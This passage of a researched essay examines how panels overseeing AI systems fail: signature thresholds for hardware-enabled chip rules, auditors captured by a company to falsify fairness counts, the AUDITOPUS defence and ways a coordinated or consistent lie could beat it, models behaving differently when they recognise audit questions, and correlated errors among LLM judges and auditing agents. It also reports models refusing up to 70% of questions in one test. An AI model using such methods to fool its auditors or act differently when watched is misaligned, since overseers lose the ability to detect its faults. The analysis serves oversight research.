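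The proposal doesn't settle on one quorum. Petrie and Aarne give a program that accepts an update once k of n listed parties have signed it, but they leave k open. The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires every approver to sign. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, but the design doesn't fix their number.

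Each set of rules would expire after a certain time, for example three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version for ever. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some of them can extend the old ones. With three approvers, the possible thresholds work out as follows:

| Action | Signatures needed | Approvers who can force it | Approvers who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce new rules | 3 | 3 | 1 |
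| Extend the old rules, if a majority must sign | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extend the old rules, if one signature is enough | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the rules expire without an extension, the chips lock down. The lockdown works like a default output in a coin toss, because an approver that prefers it can try to get it by refusing to sign. An approver that could secretly bypass the controls on its own chips could gain a great deal by disabling everyone else's.

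Requiring two of the three approvers to sign an extension stops one approver from cheating alone, but lets two approvers threaten the third with a lockdown. Requiring only one signature prevents that threat, but all three could then publicly agree to stricter rules while one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, although an approver might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.

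The alternative is to let k of n votes change the rules, so that no single approver has a veto. Blocking a change then takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* states. If a change needs six of nine votes, three opponents still leave six supporters, so it takes four to block it. A state that negotiated for three votes, expecting them to give it a veto, would not have one.

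Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change the list of signers or the number of signatures that future updates need. Six of nine parties could therefore approve an update that removes the other three. Only chip rules that no update could change would protect the minority, but then nobody could fix a mistake in those rules without the users' cooperation.

Smaller states might share one signature. If ten of them decide by a majority of six, any five can withhold the group's signature, and under the basic design this stops new rules for everyone. This arithmetic holds as long as the people who are supposed to control each signature really do. That condition failed at Ronin, where the system correctly counted the five required signatures even though one attacker had supplied them all.

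### What an audit has that a protocol lacks

A panel of auditors differs from these chips in several ways, some of which make it safer than the theorems suggest. A court can order a company to hand over its records, just as the judge in Blum's protocol could make both sides finish. In the draw with sealed digits, a court could later make the company open the digit it withheld, which would reveal the run it was trying to avoid. Cleve's theorem doesn't cover this case, because in its setting nobody can compel the parties to finish.

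People inside a coalition can also change sides. Cryptographers normally assume that corrupted parties stay loyal to the adversary, but competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member who confesses. Idowu and colleagues describe a cartel of truck manufacturers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, a member, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. An auditor who has helped hide a fault might confess for the same reason, and so might any company employee who knows about it, if the law protects them.

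Repeated dealings can help an auditor detect cheating. The company that forces a redraw whenever the bad run comes up would do so about once every ten months, and an auditor who kept records might eventually become suspicious. But repeated dealings also risk cultural capture, which is why some regulators rotate their staff.

Other features of an audit make the panel weaker. Just as the three firms could lie about their fraud losses, a company can give five honest auditors the same falsified log, and all five may correctly conclude that it looks fine. The panel's corruption threshold does not protect against this, because no auditor needs to be captured.

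The auditors also have no agreed function to compute. In OpenAI's test for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, but also as a limit on their usefulness. Given the same figures, one honest auditor might call the refusals caution and another might call them a fault. With k = 3, two captured auditors on a panel of five can't suppress an alarm that the other three all support, but they can if one of those three honestly disagrees.

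## Panels that pool their results, and panels that fail together

Some audits do compute an agreed function, such as demographic parity, which is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a language model that moderates comments flags 21% of comments mentioning Christians and 44% of comments mentioning Muslims, the difference is −0.23. A regulator that accepts differences of up to 0.05 either way would fail this model, and honest auditors with the same data would all agree.

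A single auditor may not have enough data, though. Hospitals and employers hold realistic test cases, but each has only its own patients' or applicants' records, which are too sensitive to share. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUDITOPUS, a system that lets such auditors measure the difference together without a central server. "Fairness" in the title means demographic parity, which is unrelated to who learns the result of a computation.

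### Adding up the counts

Each auditor puts its own questions to the model and shares only four numbers: how many questions concerned the first group, how many of those got a positive decision, and the same two counts for the second group. Everybody adds up the counts and calculates the difference once, from the totals. An invented example with two auditors shows why they don't just average their results:

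| | Comments about group A | Flagged | Comments about group B | Flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Second auditor | 10 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 15 | 110 | 51 | −0.33 |

Each auditor finds no difference, so the average is 0. Pooling their totals gives −0.33, the same result one auditor with all 220 comments would have found. The two results differ because most comments about group B are in the second auditor's collection, where the model flags half of all comments. Demographic parity is defined over the whole population, so −0.33 is the right answer, though it doesn't settle whether the model discriminates. When Biswas and colleagues divided real comments very unevenly among 20 auditors, many of the auditors' own estimates had the wrong sign.

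Adding up counts works only if the counts are true. The researchers added captured auditors to the 20 honest ones and let each invent as many comments as the largest honest auditor had, all about Muslims and none flagged. Two captured auditors moved the estimate from −0.23 into the accepted band, and a third pushed it past 0. The real data contain about 17,600 comments that mention Muslims, so roughly 12,000 invented ones are enough to lower the flagged share from 44% to 26%. If nothing limits the size of a report, one captured auditor can do this alone.

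More than 90% of this panel is honest, far above any threshold in the theorems. But a party can lie about its own data even in a fully secure protocol, so the theorems don't guarantee that the panel's counts are true.

The usual statistical remedy, taking the median of the auditors' figures or dropping the extreme ones, works badly here. An honest auditor with an unusual collection also looks extreme, and the panel needs that auditor's data to represent everybody.

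### Checking each auditor against its own past

AUDITOPUS instead has auditors compare each report with the same auditor's earlier ones. They work in rounds of 300 questions and sign their running totals. An honest auditor draws its questions at random from a fixed collection, so its proportions should stay about the same from round to round. A captured auditor that keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the honest ones will report proportions that don't match its earlier signed totals.

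For each new batch, the recipients check three proportions: the share of questions about the first group, and the share of positive decisions in each group. They calculate how many standard deviations each one is from the value expected from the auditor's history, take the largest, and cap it at 8. If the result is S, the batch gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)².

In the attack that Biswas and colleagues tested, a captured auditor begins with a neutral batch of 150 questions per group, half with positive decisions. If it claims 150 positive decisions out of 150 for the first group, it is about 12 standard deviations from the expected 75. The cap limits this deviation to 8, which gives a weight of 1/81, so the 300 invented answers count as fewer than four. An honest batch that deviates by one standard deviation keeps a quarter of its weight.

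At the end, each auditor sends its estimate to a regulator, who takes the median. Captured auditors always send 0. The table shows how often the regulator wrongly passed the model, averaged over tests with 1 to 19 captured auditors alongside 20 honest ones. In the table, "Median" means that auditors combine their rates by taking medians instead of adding up counts.

| Decision and groups compared | True difference | No defence | Median | AUDITOPUS |
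|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a nurse, men and women | −0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Flagged as toxic, Christian and Muslim | −0.228 | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Flagged as toxic, Christian and Jewish | −0.190 | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Labelled a physician, women and men | −0.148 | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| Labelled a teacher, men and women | −0.063 | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| Flagged as toxic, Black and White | −0.060 | 97% | 68% | 78% |

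In the physician case with 23% of the auditors captured, AUDITOPUS's error stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 however unevenly the researchers divided the data, while the median's error reached 0.26. Even with 19 of 39 auditors captured (49%), AUDITOPUS never passed a model in the first four rows.

The last two models are just outside the accepted band, so an error of little more than 0.01 is enough to pass them. With 19 captured auditors, AUDITOPUS passed the teacher model in 20% of the tests and the last model in all of them. It also passed the last model half the time when every auditor was honest, because honest batches lose weight by chance. The median passed that model slightly less often, although its estimates were further from the truth.

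This design also couldn't tolerate much more than 49% of auditors being captured, because its final step, taking the median, needs an honest majority. When 19 of the 39 estimates are 0, the median is the honest estimate closest to 0. If 21 captured auditors reported 0 alongside 20 honest ones, the median would be 0 whatever the honest auditors had found.

### Nineteen cheats acting alone

Biswas and colleagues assume that each captured auditor colludes with the company but doesn't share its counts or plans with the others. So the tests cover up to 19 auditors cheating separately, but not even two cheating together. The assumption seems strange, because a company that has captured 19 auditors could easily coordinate them itself.

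An obvious plan for a coalition would be to lie consistently. An auditor that reports 300 unflagged comments about Muslims in every round never contradicts its own record. The scoring formula would give its tenth batch a weight of about 0.65, compared with 0.25 for an honest batch that is off by one standard deviation.

Biswas and colleagues reply that a consistent liar can't adjust to the honest auditors' numbers. But the two that succeeded in the single exchange didn't adjust either. A company that knows its model's real rates could work out the total lie in advance and divide it among the auditors it has captured, so that each one's figures looked ordinary. Every captured auditor in the experiments adjusted to the honest numbers, so the experiments don't show how well the defence works against a lie planned in advance.

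The system also depends on somebody vetting the auditors, so that the company can't join under twenty names. As at Ronin, counting identities is a poor way to tell how many people control them.

The last important assumption is that the company can't recognise audit questions. If it could, it might treat both groups alike when answering auditors but still treat them differently among its users. All 20 honest auditors would then report the same wrong figure, and comparing their reports with each other or with their earlier ones wouldn't reveal the error.

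### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Honest auditors can also be wrong together when nobody is deceiving them. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. Designers of safety-critical software worried about this in the 1980s, and some had several teams write the same program separately, then combined the programs' outputs by voting. The Airbus A310's wing-flap control system used two such programs. Calculations of how much this approach helped usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

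Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The students produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

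Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If programs with that average rate had failed independently, the chance of seeing this even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the average failure rate of three-program systems as 0.004%, about 17 times lower than that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been nearly 500 times lower than a single program's.

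The programs could fail together even when their mistakes were different. Some faults were in unrelated parts of the code but produced wrong answers for the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this, and that a group led by NASA had since reached the same conclusion as theirs with 20 programs from four universities. They claimed only that independence had to be rejected for their particular problem. Even this limited result undermines the argument that auditors will make different mistakes simply because they work separately.

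### The effective number of auditors

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the engineers' mathematics to audits of AI agents. It starts with the correlation ρ between two auditors' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the auditors always miss the same faults. If one auditor misses a fault with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, then

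P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both probabilities are p, this becomes p² + ρp(1 − p). If two auditors each miss 20% of faults, the share that both miss is 4% when ρ is 0 and 20% when ρ is 1, so the second auditor adds nothing when ρ is 1.

For a larger panel, we can ask how many independent auditors would be equally informative. The share of n independent auditors who miss a fault has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel is worth

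n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, five auditors are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than two.

This effective number describes how reliable the panel's average is. To find the chance that every auditor misses the same fault, we also need to know why the misses coincide. In the simplest model, a shared cause sometimes makes the whole panel miss a fault, and otherwise the auditors miss faults independently.

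Take five auditors who each miss a fault with probability 0.2. If they are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 faults. Now let half of each auditor's misses have a shared cause. That cause blinds all five with probability 0.1. The rest of the time, each misses the fault with probability 1/9, which keeps the individual rate at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all five miss it is now

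0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10,

or about 300 times as high. Adding auditors with the same blind spot can't bring it below 0.1. Just two auditors with nothing in common would do better, since they both miss the fault with probability 0.04.

The damage depends on how many votes an alarm needs:

| Votes needed for an alarm, out of five | Faults missed if the auditors are independent | Faults missed if half of each one's misses have a shared cause |
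|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 50.1% |

A shared cause does the most harm to the rule that is hardest for the company to corrupt, under which one honest auditor is enough to raise an alarm. It helps the rules in the last two rows, because they fail when one or two auditors miss a fault, and this happens less often when misses occur together.

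The model assumes that a shared cause blinds everybody with certainty. If some faults are simply harder to spot than others, each extra auditor still has a chance of finding them. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit the point to Taiko Toeda, compare the two explanations for reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44:

| Reviewers | All miss, if a shared cause blinds everyone | All miss, if some faults are just harder |
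|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The two columns are identical for one or two reviewers, so we can't use studies that report only the correlation between pairs to judge whether a large panel is worth paying for.

### How often AI judges are wrong together

Most measurements of such correlations come from AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Developers often use several judges and trust the verdict more when the judges agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, substantially more so among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture.

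In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%.

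Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine were worth no more on a second test, where each question had a definite answer. Asking the nine to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer and stronger models, which had to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The table gives the measured correlations and the effective numbers that follow from them:

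| Panel | Judges | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and the five smaller models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.56, any number of judges like the three in the third row would be worth less than two independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

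Mixing strong and weak models helped, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five smaller models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three models in the third row got 93.3% by themselves. A panel with more independent members can still be less accurate if the new members are worse.

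Ignoring the correlation can also change a study's conclusion. In some of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant result in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one piece of evidence.

None of these studies establishes why the errors coincide. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists possible reasons, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders, but its data can't distinguish between them.

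### From judges to auditors

These correlations were measured on models grading text, so applying them to audits takes further assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander start from Kohli's result that nine judges are worth about two, and assume that an AI auditor misses 10% of faults. Under the shared-cause model, up to 46% of its misses would then have a cause in common with those of the system it audits. The corresponding range in the international safety standard IEC 61508 is 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems built to differ from each other. The comparison is worrying, but Kohli's result is its only input measured on AI, and that measurement did not come from an audit.

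Ghanem and Al-Bander's most striking figure is even further from a measurement. They consider an internal audit team that checks a company's AI agent using a second agent from the same model family. If the first agent has fallen for a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the team has a 5.9% chance of catching and reporting it. To get this figure, they assumed that 90% of the agents' misses have a shared cause and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn readers not to quote such figures as detection rates for real systems.

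We know even less about human evaluators. Nobody seems to have measured whether the groups that now assess AI companies miss the same faults. These groups share funders, former colleagues and AI tools, any of which could give them the same blind spots.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment that could replace the chosen numbers for AI auditors with measured ones. Researchers would plant known faults in test agents, have other agents audit them, and count how often the auditors missed the same faults. Some auditors would share a model with the audited agent and others would share nothing with it. Each panel would need at least three members, because with two, researchers couldn't tell a fault that no auditor can find from one that is just hard to find.
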